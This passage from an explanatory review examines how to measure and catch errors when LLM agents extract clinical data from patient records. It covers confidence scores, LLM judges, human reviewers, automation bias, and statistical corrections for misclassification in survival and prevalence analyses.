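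To catch errors, confidence scores have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several kinds of score on 10,705 answers to general questions. When the model stated its own confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.07. But the model gave only eight different scores, and at a threshold of 0.5 the software accepted almost every answer. Of the accepted answers, 82% were right, compared with 80% of all the model's answers.

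The best score came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. It was less well calibrated, with a gap of 0.22, but 95% of the answers it accepted were right. Judging from the other reported figures, it accepted about 65% of answers. A hospital with a local model could build such a classifier, but a commercial service may not give access to the internal numbers. The study used a model with only 2 billion parameters, and the classifier did worse on unfamiliar types of question.

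Agreement between runs may also help catch errors, but it can't expose an error that the agent makes every time. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested it on agents doing other kinds of work, such as programming. In the tenth of tasks where ten runs agreed most, 87% of answers were right. In the tenth with the highest confidence, the figure was 90% using the agent's stated confidence and 98% using the paper's own method. Dropping the tenth of tasks with the lowest confidence under that method raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points.

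Agreement is more informative when combined with other evidence. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system for extracting fields from documents that combines agreement across several calls with the model's token probabilities, document quality and page layout. The combination reduced a measure of error across all thresholds by 70% compared with token probabilities alone. Document quality could be especially useful for old scanned letters, where every run may misread the same word.

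A form may also need a different threshold for each field. *RadAnnotate* (2026) set separate thresholds for different kinds of label in radiology reports. With the strictest settings, the software accepted 140 of 255 reports. No threshold produced an acceptable score for the label for uncertain findings, so every report with that label went to a person.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can assess free text that fixed rules can't check, at a scale experts can't match. *Artificial Authority*, a review, cites a judge that scored a record summary in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. The judge's agreement with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), a judge with explicit criteria classified patients' conversations with an AI about surgery and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the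 classifications.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other too, and when they do, no judge can match all of them. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. In one large benchmark, agreement between clinicians and a panel of models was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 between clinicians.

Average agreement doesn't show which errors a judge misses. To measure this, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies in total, planting one error in each. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies. A judge's discrimination is the share of faulty copies it flags minus the share of correct originals it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

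Judges given only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, such as a skipped laboratory check. Adding the tool calls raised their discrimination on these errors from about zero to almost 0.5. Adding the record system's responses as well raised it to 0.81, and the judges then flagged only 7% of correct runs.

The rule-based checker and the judges missed different errors. The table shows how many planted errors the checker caught and how many a majority of the six judges caught when given the full trajectory.

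| Planted error | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Action that contradicts a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

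Rules and judges together caught 97%. The study can't show how often the rules raise false alarms, because it included only originals that passed them.

Misreported values are the errors most relevant to record extraction, and judges were worst at catching them. When judges saw the agent's written reasoning, their discrimination on these errors fell by 0.18. In 9 of the 40 explanations Ghafouri examined, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still passed the run. Software that compares the reported number with the number the tool returned would be a better first check.

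Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when few runs are faulty. If a share *q* of runs are faulty, and the judge flags a share *s* of the faulty runs and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of its warnings that are correct is *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)). For the strongest judge in the study, that share is 25% when 1% of runs are faulty and 63% when 5% are.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts. In letters to cancer patients, the best judge missed 10% of the major or critical errors that experts marked and raised many false alarms. The researchers concluded that judges could help decide what a person should check first but shouldn't be the only evaluators.

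Judges were also biased towards text written by models. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but gpt-oss-120b did so in only 66.3%. A hospital that used such a judge to compare an agent's summaries with its staff's could overrate the agent. Medical training didn't solve these problems. MedGemma, a medical model, had the strongest bias towards model-written text in this study, and in the planted-error study it was the only judge to miss tenfold overdoses.

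A judge with similar training to the agent may also have the same gaps in its knowledge and so approve the agent's mistakes. Adding more judges may not help much. In Ghafouri's study, six judges together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, only slightly better than the best single judge's 0.81, because they tended to miss the same errors. Few studies look for such problems. Of the 49 that Li and colleagues reviewed, 36 did no bias testing and 13 involved no human experts in validating the judge.

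### Why judges overlook omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice missing facts, using 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. The judges also received the consultation transcript. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation.

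Eight basic judge designs scored the flawed note lower than the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, this fell to between 50% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the wording or asking the judge eight times didn't make it usable for detecting missing facts. Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no sentence for the judge to compare with the transcript.

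The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that split this work into several steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so even the version that caught more omissions missed almost two-thirds of the notes that had one. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere.

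Other studies also suggest that completeness is hard to judge. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, kappa between the judge and a senior specialist was 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a specialized tool for finding omissions in hospital summaries. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 56.4% of the omissions it flagged, compared with 33.2% of those flagged by a GPT-5-mini judge. Both clinicians confirmed only 28.4% of the tool's flagged omissions, so they often disagreed about which missing facts mattered.

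Some omissions are easier to catch in registry forms, because the form lists the fields and software can search the record again for each blank one. A table of cancer treatments has no preset list of rows, so a second system has to search the whole record for treatments, and it may miss the same ones as the agent.

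## How accurate are people, and does their review catch the agent's errors?

People review the values that software can't resolve, and most studies treat a person's answer as correct. But people also misread records and overlook documents, so an agent's error rate is hard to judge without a human error rate for comparison.

### How often people get it wrong

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) checked data that staff in Tübingen, Germany, had entered in a research database about patients who had received radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A medical physicist reviewed the entries for ten patients, with up to 61 fields each, and changed about 7.5% of the values. Most corrections were to the date of diagnosis and the date of the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. The true error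 rate may be higher, because the physicist was checking existing entries and may have let doubtful ones stand.

Staff also left fields blank. For 24 of 90 other patients, they entered no date for the first ECOG score, although the notes contained one for 23 of the 24. The study's model, Llama 3.1 8B, filled in these blanks, but only 14 of its dates were right. On the ten test patients, the model matched the corrected data 83.8% of the time, so the staff did better than this very small model.

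In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) tested whether five local models were nearly as accurate as people on 300 German radiology reports from Basel. Two coders, either medical students or doctors, read each report independently. If they agreed, their answer became the reference standard, and if not, a senior oncologist decided. The researchers set a noninferiority margin of 5 percentage points in advance, so a model passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for its accuracy minus human accuracy lay above −5 points.

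| Task | People | Best model (gpt-oss-120b) | Difference in points (90% interval) | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each body site has metastases | 98.4% | 97.6% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | 5 of 5 |
| Response to treatment | 86.0% | 78.3% | −7.7 (−11.6 to −3.8) | 0 of 5 |

The margin was generous for metastases. Only 193 of the 2,634 answers were "present", so a program that always answered "absent" would have scored 92.7%, 5.7 points below the coders. Llama 3.3 passed even though more than a third of the metastases it reported weren't there. Passweg and colleagues describe the margin as a test of whether a model is worth developing further, not as a limit for clinical safety.

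The human scores are also less independent than they look, because most of the reference standard came from the coders' own answers. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If they agree on a share *p<sub>o</sub>* of answers, and every agreed answer is scored as correct, their average accuracy is *p<sub>o</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>o</sub>*)/2. They agreed on 96.6% of the metastasis questions, which gives 98.3%, almost exactly the reported figure. This method counts any mistake that both coders made as correct.

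Two senior oncologists later reviewed the answers where gpt-oss-120b differed from the reference, without knowing which answer came from the model. They did not confirm the reference in 14 of 64 cases about treatment response. With the revised reference, the model passed on that task too. But as in Munich, the recheck covered only mismatches, so it could raise the model's score but not lower it.

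In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) compared 15 open models with people on reports in Dutch, English and Czech. On the five sets of reports where they measured agreement between people, that agreement ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, and the best model scored between 0.70 and 0.85. The two figures differed by at most 0.05 on any set.

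That result doesn't mean the models were as accurate as the people, because each model's score compares it with the final agreed answers, while the human figure compares one person with another. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, are both right only 81% of the time. A model that matched the agreed answers 81% of the time would look as accurate as those two people, although it made nearly twice as many errors as either. Spaanderman and colleagues also picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt using the same reports they scored them on, which favours the models.

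All three studies tested prompts rather than agents, and the models only had to read a report or note that someone had already selected. The Munich study is a closer comparison because its agent had to search whole records. The agent's errors in that study were serious more often than the oncologists' disagreements were.

### People who correct a model's output

In practice, a hospital is likely to have people correct what the software extracts. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student at Mount Sinai in New York each filled in a research database for 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting values from MedGemma 3, a medical model with 27 billion parameters. The model had worked through the notes in a fixed sequence, so it was not an agent.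 The interface showed the source of each value, and one click opened the full note with the relevant text highlighted.

| | By hand | Correcting model output |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Values that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time for the date of diagnosis | 65 seconds | 13 seconds |

Accuracy rose by 21 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 32), mostly in fields whose evidence was spread over several notes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people working by hand under time pressure stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention. The patients had a median of 279 notes, so 9.4 minutes allowed about two seconds per note. The 68% accuracy therefore reflects a quick search, and a careful abstractor would probably do better.

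This kind of review seems to fail when the model misses a value, because the interface then gives the reviewer nothing to correct. The model returned nothing for three of the 12 fields on which the team tested it, and averaged 92% accuracy on the other nine. The comparison of people excluded fields that were systematically missing or had fewer than four entries, so the 89% may leave out some of the fields where the model did worst.

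Another weakness is that one clinician created the reference standard alone. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the reference matched two clinicians when they agreed with each other. The figure is 81% in the methods section but 100% in the discussion.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) reports similar gains with clinical trial protocols. Its authors work for Banting Health AI, which built the system they tested. Thirteen trial coordinators each worked on two protocols, one by hand and one by correcting a draft from a RAG system based on GPT-4o mini. The median time they reported was 150 minutes by hand and 90 minutes with the draft. An LLM judge scored the results out of 100, and the company also scored the system's drafts for 23 protocols.

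| Part of the protocol | Draft alone | By hand | Draft corrected by a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events | 78.0 | 45.5 | 76.3 |
| General information | 76.1 | 74.2 | 80.1 |
| Eligibility criteria | 77.6 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Treatments | 68.6 | 55.5 | 67.3 |
| Site requirements | 46.2 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Schedule of visits | 71.3 | 66.0 | 68.6 |

The corrected drafts scored better than manual work in most categories, but they scored close to the uncorrected drafts in every category except eligibility criteria. This suggests that the coordinators may have left the drafts mostly unchanged. The data are too limited to confirm this, because the scores for people come from only 5 to 11 tasks per category and a different mix of protocols.

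### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, describes two kinds of mistake that people can make when reviewing a machine's output. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. In a related effect called anchoring, the first answer a person sees pulls their judgment towards it.

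Researchers can measure how often people notice wrong output by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

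Doctors who received only sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, its accuracy on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 29 points lower.

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to review, in which primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project.

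Experienced reviewers also make more errors when a suggestion is wrong, though fewer than inexperienced reviewers do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 80% and 20%.

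None of these experiments involved extracted values, and their error rates were unusually high. The Essen physicians rejected only about one value in 29. A reviewer who so rarely sees a bad value may become less alert than the people in these experiments, but a registry value with a source is much easier to check than a diagnosis.

Some evidence about human review is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. However, the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The review *For the record* reports that human checking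 cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which visual explanations did not stop biased recommendations from lowering clinicians' accuracy. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the source should therefore help a reviewer catch a miscopied blood value, but it helps much less if the agent never opened the right document.

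### Errors outside the cited passage

A person who reads only the cited passage will miss evidence elsewhere in the record, just as an automatic verifier would. In the lymphoma example, both would read the clinic letter and approve the November date. To find the September scan, the person would have to search the record themselves, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Missing information is even harder for reviewers to catch, although doctors notice some gaps when they use AI summaries in their work. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries. They reported missing information more often than invented information, but their comments could include only the gaps they noticed.

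This is one reason acceptance rates are usually higher than blind agreement. A reviewer who sees a value only has to decide whether it is acceptable, while a person working blind has to choose one. The two methods can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent extracts 100 values, of which 10 are wrong. Of the 90 acceptable values, 20 are in fields with two equally defensible answers, such as a treatment date that differs by a day between two letters.

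- A reviewer who sees the values accepts all 90 and overlooks 4 of the 10 errors. The acceptance rate is 94%.
- A perfect expert working blind matches the 70 clear values and, by chance, about half of the 20 others. Blind agreement is 80%.

The agent's answers were defensible 90% of the time, so the first method overstates its accuracy and the second understates it. This partly explains the difference between the 96.5% acceptance rate in Essen and the Munich agent's 80.1%.

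### What clinicians need to judge the output

The September 2026 study *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* gives the most detailed account of what reviewers want. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months designing an extraction tool, Libretto, with nine researchers, mostly doctors, from seven cancer teams at two US institutions. They recorded and analysed 28 working sessions. Libretto ran GPT-5 mini separately on sections of notes, so it was not an agent.

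The clinicians found links from each value to the highlighted source text extremely useful. They also wanted the tool to account for how reliable each source was for the question. One would take a diagnosis date only from a pathology specimen or an operation, never from a clinician's note. Another trusted the diagnostics section of a pathology report over the clinical history in the same report. The clinicians struggled to turn such judgments into instructions for the model, and they encountered barriers in 12 of their 14 extraction tasks.

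They also wanted to test the tool on patients it was likely to get wrong, such as someone first diagnosed at stage 2 who later reached stage 4. Libretto couldn't find such patients because the information needed to identify them was itself hard to find in the notes. Some asked for confidence ratings or a range of possible dates to see where the model was unsure.

The clinicians had no good way to decide when the output was accurate enough. One clinician checked five patients at a time, adjusted the instructions until the results looked right, and then ran the agent on 100. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because the instructions keep changing and are adjusted to fit the same patients used to check them.

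The researchers often misjudged which data would be hard to extract. Cancer stage, which one doctor expected to be easy, was among the hardest because it changes over time and different doctors describe it differently. The same doctor expected the reasons for treatment decisions to be hard, but the model could report them in free text. Reviewers who focus on the fields that seem difficult may therefore overlook the ones with the most errors. The study involved only nine researchers, whom the team also invited to be co-authors, so other hospitals may find different problems.

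### Three ways to review

A hospital can have people check every value against its cited passage, check only flagged values plus a random sample of the rest, or extract everything again without seeing the agent's answers. To compare the three, suppose an agent returns 1,000 values and 60 are wrong. The cited passage contradicts 30 of the wrong values and supports the other 30, for which the agent missed a better document.

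The figures here are illustrative assumptions. Checking a passage takes 15 seconds, and searching the record takes 2 minutes. Reviewers who see the agent's value catch 80% of the errors that are detectable from the text they are shown, and people who work without seeing the agent's value are right 92% of the time. The flags pick out 150 values, which include 24 of the errors, so they perform about as well as the flags in *EviSearch*. The random sample contains 100 of the other 850 values.

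| Review | Time | Errors found | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value against its cited passage | 4 hours | 24 of 60 | Every error caused by a missed document |
| Flagged values and a random sample, with a search of the record | 8 hours | About 23 of 60 | Most errors in unflagged values |
| Blind second extraction, with a third person settling differences | About 40 hours | At least 55 of 60 | Errors that both made in the same way |

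Checking passages finds the most errors per hour, but it cannot reveal the 30 errors caused by missed documents, however careful the reviewers are. The second method takes twice as long to find about as many errors, but it can catch missed documents, and reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how many errors remain. If they find three errors in the 100 sampled values, they can estimate that about 3% of the unflagged values are wrong, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%.

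Babaeipour and colleagues used the second method to check their reference answers, which GPT-5 had chosen or written. Human experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also reviewed 24 random answers and upheld them all, but with so small a sample, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. Because the experts were confirming GPT-5's decisions, they may have accepted some that they would not have reached on their own.

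Blind extraction takes a lot of work, partly because people make mistakes too. In the example, the second person gets about 75 values wrong that the agent got right, and someone has to settle those differences as well. The method also works less well if people and agents make the same mistakes. A person in a hurry might stop at the same clinic letter as the agent and also enter November.

A variant needs only one reviewer, who enters an answer before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. The reviewer still has to search the record for each value, so the method suits a few difficult fields better than a whole form. A hospital in Essen could use it for the dates of progression, relapse and death, and check most of the other 71 fields against the passages the agent cites.

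## How much error can each use of the data tolerate?

The amount of review a hospital needs depends on how the data will be used. The same mistakes by an agent can leave a list of trial candidates useful but make a comparison of two drugs badly wrong.

### Finding patients with a rare condition

Suppose an agent searches the records of 10,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. The agent's sensitivity (recall) is 95%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag, is 98%.

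| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 196 | 386 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,604 | 9,614 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The agent classifies 97.9% of the patients correctly, but only 190 of the 386 it flags (49%) have the condition. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, which is the same as precision. It falls when the condition is rarer. At a prevalence of 20%, it would be 92% for the same agent.

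For trial recruitment, it may be fine if only 49% of the selected patients have the disease. Staff would read 386 records instead of 10,000 and miss ten candidates. But if a researcher used the 386 patients as a study group without checking them, about half would not have the disease. A drug that helps only people with the disease would then look about half as effective as it is.

A researcher who only wants to know how common the condition is can correct the count. Let *ρ* be the true prevalence, *ρ*\* the share of patients flagged, *α* the sensitivity and *β* the specificity. The flagged patients are the true cases found plus the false alarms, so *ρ*\* = *αρ* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *ρ*). Solving for *ρ* gives the formula that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain:

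*ρ* = (*ρ*\* + *β* − 1) / (*α* + *β* − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0386 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0186 / 0.93 = 0.02, the true 2%. It recovers the number of patients with the condition but doesn't identify which of the flagged patients have it.

The formula cannot be used if *α* + *β* = 1, because the agent then flags people with and without the condition equally often. It can also give impossible answers. If the agent flagged only 1.5% of patients, fewer than the 2% expected from false alarms alone, the estimate would be −0.5%. A researcher can see that this is wrong, but may not notice an error in a plausible estimate based on another hospital's sensitivity and specificity. With 3.86% of patients flagged, the estimated prevalence would be 0.9% if the specificity were 97%, and 3.0% if it were 99%.

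Edwards and colleagues give a real example with HIV tests in pregnancy. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the specificity was estimated from only 32 people, and the corrected prevalence had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The true prevalence could have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

### Errors that weaken an effect and errors that create one

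In a comparison of two treatments, misclassification is random (or nondifferential) if the agent makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, and systematic (or differential) if the rates differ. In these invented examples, the agent looks for a side effect in equal numbers of patients on drugs A and B.

| What the agent does | True rate, A and B | Measured rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
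| Finds 80% of cases on both drugs, with false alarms in 5% of the other patients | 20% and 10% | 20% and 12.5% |
| Finds 90% of cases on A and 70% on B, with no false alarms | 20% and 20% | 18% and 14% |
| Finds 90% of cases on A and 75% on B, with no false alarms | 20% and 24% | 18% and 18% |

In the first example, drug A still looks worse, but the side effect appears 1.6 times as common instead of twice. In the second, the errors create a difference between two equally safe drugs, and in the third, they hide a real one. The answer is better in the first example than in the other two, even though the agent is right about fewer patients (93% rather than 96%).

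Error rates could easily differ between treatments. Patients on a new drug may have more scans and longer letters, which give the agent more chances to find a side effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes this problem for a study of a new antibiotic in which a model searches patients' notes for rashes and allergic reactions.

Errors that average zero can still bias the comparison between treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for a simple regression, where the measured effect equals the true effect plus Cov(*Z*, *ε*) / Var(*Z*). *Z* is 1 for one treatment and 0 for the other, and *ε* is the error in the outcome. If an agent dates progression a month late on drug A and a month early on drug B, the average error across two equal groups is zero, but the measured difference between the drugs is off by two months.

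An error in one variable can also cause correlated errors in others, as *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) warns. For example, a wrong diagnosis date changes both a patient's survival time and which treatment counts as the first. When errors are correlated in this way, even random errors no longer reliably make an effect look smaller.

*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (Xie, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with real patients. The researchers asked whether people with an autoimmune disease have more immune side effects from a type of cancer immunotherapy. Experts had reviewed the records of all 1,026 patients, and algorithms had labelled the same patients from those records. The researchers compared the results using the hazard ratio, the rate of events in one group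 divided by the rate in the other.

With the algorithms' labels, the hazard ratio was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09), which suggests that autoimmune disease raises the risk. With the experts' labels, it was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), which gives no sign of a higher risk. The algorithms may not have used a language model, but an agent that made similar errors would cause the same problem.

Missed cases may do more damage than false positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined an analysis in which a language model had labelled who received a treatment, and found that correcting the missed cases removed all of the bias, while correcting the false positives removed none. This result comes from one dataset, but omissions are also common among record agents.

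### What wrong dates do to a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive, or still free of progression, at each point in time. The usual method multiplies a factor of 1 − *d*/*n* for each time an event occurs, where *d* is the number of events and *n* the number of patients still under observation.

Suppose ten patients start treatment. Five die, at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, and the other five are alive at 24 months, so survival at 24 months is 50%. If the agent misses the deaths at 8 and 16 months and records each patient's last visit instead, those two patients leave the calculation without counting as deaths. Estimated survival at 24 months is then 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6, or 66%.

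If the agent instead finds all five deaths but dates each one two months late, survival at 24 months is still 50%, and the median rises from 20 to 22 months. In a comparison of two drugs, much of the error cancels out if the agent dates deaths equally late for both. Missing more deaths on one drug than on the other would make the drug with more missed deaths look better.

### Correcting many labels with a few expert ones

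A researcher doesn't have to choose between thousands of imperfect labels and a few hundred expert ones. Prediction-powered inference combines them. To estimate an average, it takes the mean of the model's labels for the unchecked patients and adds the mean difference between expert and model for the checked ones:

estimate = (1/*n<sub>u</sub>*) Σ *Ŷ<sub>i</sub>* + (1/*n<sub>ℓ</sub>*) Σ (*Y<sub>i</sub>* − *Ŷ<sub>i</sub>*)

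*Ŷ* is the model's label, *Y* is the expert's, and *n<sub>u</sub>* and *n<sub>ℓ</sub>* are the numbers of unchecked and checked patients. Suppose an agent reports progression within a year for 31% of 9,600 unchecked patients. Experts check another 400, chosen at random, and find progression in 136 (34%). The agent reports it in 120 (30%) of the same 400, because it misses 24 cases and wrongly reports 8. The correction is therefore +4 percentage points.

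| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's labels alone | 31% | ±0.9 points |
| Expert labels alone | 34% | ±4.6 points |
| Both combined | 35% | ±2.9 points |

Using the agent's labels alone gives the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the agent's mistakes. Without the agent, experts would have to check about 1,000 patients to match the margin from combining its labels with expert checks of 400.

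*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three main assumptions of the method. The checked patients must come from the same population as the rest, as they do in a random sample. The model's inputs must be available for every patient. The model must not have learned from the checked patients, because its errors on them would then be unusually rare and the confidence interval too narrow. The same problem arises for an agent if the team refines the field definitions on the 400 patients and then uses those patients for the correction.

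A hospital that reviews only flagged values would violate the first assumption. Weighting can correct for selective review if the chance of review depends on recorded characteristics and every kind of patient has some chance of being reviewed. If the chance of review depends on something unrecorded, even the expert labels alone give a biased result. The method also assumes the experts' labels are correct, so it can't remove their mistakes.

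Poor model labels don't bias the result, but with the basic formula they can make it less precise than a result from expert labels alone. Newer versions of the formula give the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. Xie and colleagues extended the approach to survival analysis and tested it by hiding some of the expert labels for their immunotherapy patients. Combining the model's labels with the remaining expert labels gave results close to those from full expert review, and more precise than those from the remaining expert labels alone.

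Even without an expert sample, a researcher can check whether plausible extraction errors would change the conclusions. The review *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* recommends this check.

### Analyses repeated with both kinds of data

The most direct test is to run the same clinical analysis on model-extracted and human-extracted data and compare the results. Flatiron Health, a US company that supplies cancer data for research, has published several such comparisons. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework they follow, called VALID, which combines accuracy measurements for each variable, automatic plausibility checks and replication of analyses.

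*Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues) compared outcomes between groups of women with advanced breast cancer. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues) estimated survival for US prostate cancer patients on particular drugs, and *Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues) did so for UK patients. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

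| Study | Result | Model-extracted | Human-extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbah and colleagues | Hazard ratio for death, Black and White patients | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Ward and colleagues | Median survival in months, hormone-pathway drugs | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| Ward and colleagues | Median survival in months, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
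| Lhoste and colleagues | Median survival in months, hormone-pathway drugs | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| Lhoste and colleagues | Median survival in months, taxanes | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

The results are close enough that most readers would draw the same conclusions from either dataset. The UK data also roughly matched the national cancer registry: one-year survival for stage IV disease was 85.4% in the UK data and 84.3% in the registry. Progression is the hardest of these outcomes to extract. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) reports nearly identical progression-free survival from model-extracted and human-extracted data across 14 cancers. The model was based on Claude, according to *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (Clinical Research News,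 2025).

This evidence is encouraging but has gaps. The company was testing its own data. The cohorts also differed in size (25,055 and 8,530 patients in the breast cancer study), so the comparison was not between two readings of the same records, and errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Ward and colleagues list diagnoses, disease status and treatments among the extracted items, but not deaths, so their survival results may not test whether a model can date a death. None of the results in the table compares one drug with another, where errors that differ between groups would matter most.

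An independent Korean study, *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), was less reassuring. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to process data on 1,734 breast cancer patients, while surgeons reviewed the records of 1,366 others. In a check of 50 patients, the model was right on 90.8% of the values. But the model's data contained 41 deaths and the surgeons' data only 11. The hazard ratio was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.7), although the two groups should have had similar survival.

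Kang and colleagues suggest that the surgeons overlooked deaths, but they also say that some of the model's extra deaths could be errors. The cause of the gap is unclear because the groups contained different patients, and the surgeons worked from full records while the model received extracted data. A separate check of the surgeons' data found no errors in 50 patients, but this is weak evidence that the surgeons missed no deaths. Even if missed deaths explained the whole gap, a sample of 50 would include fewer than one on average.

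### Three errors in patient care

In patient care, a single wrong value can harm a patient, even if the average error across many patients is low. The consequences in this table are inferred from how hospitals usually work, not measured.

| Error | Who acts on it | What might catch it | Whether the harm is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed penicillin allergy | The doctor who prescribes an antibiotic | The patient, if well enough to answer; prescribing software, if the allergy is also coded elsewhere | A rash usually clears up, but a severe reaction can kill within minutes |
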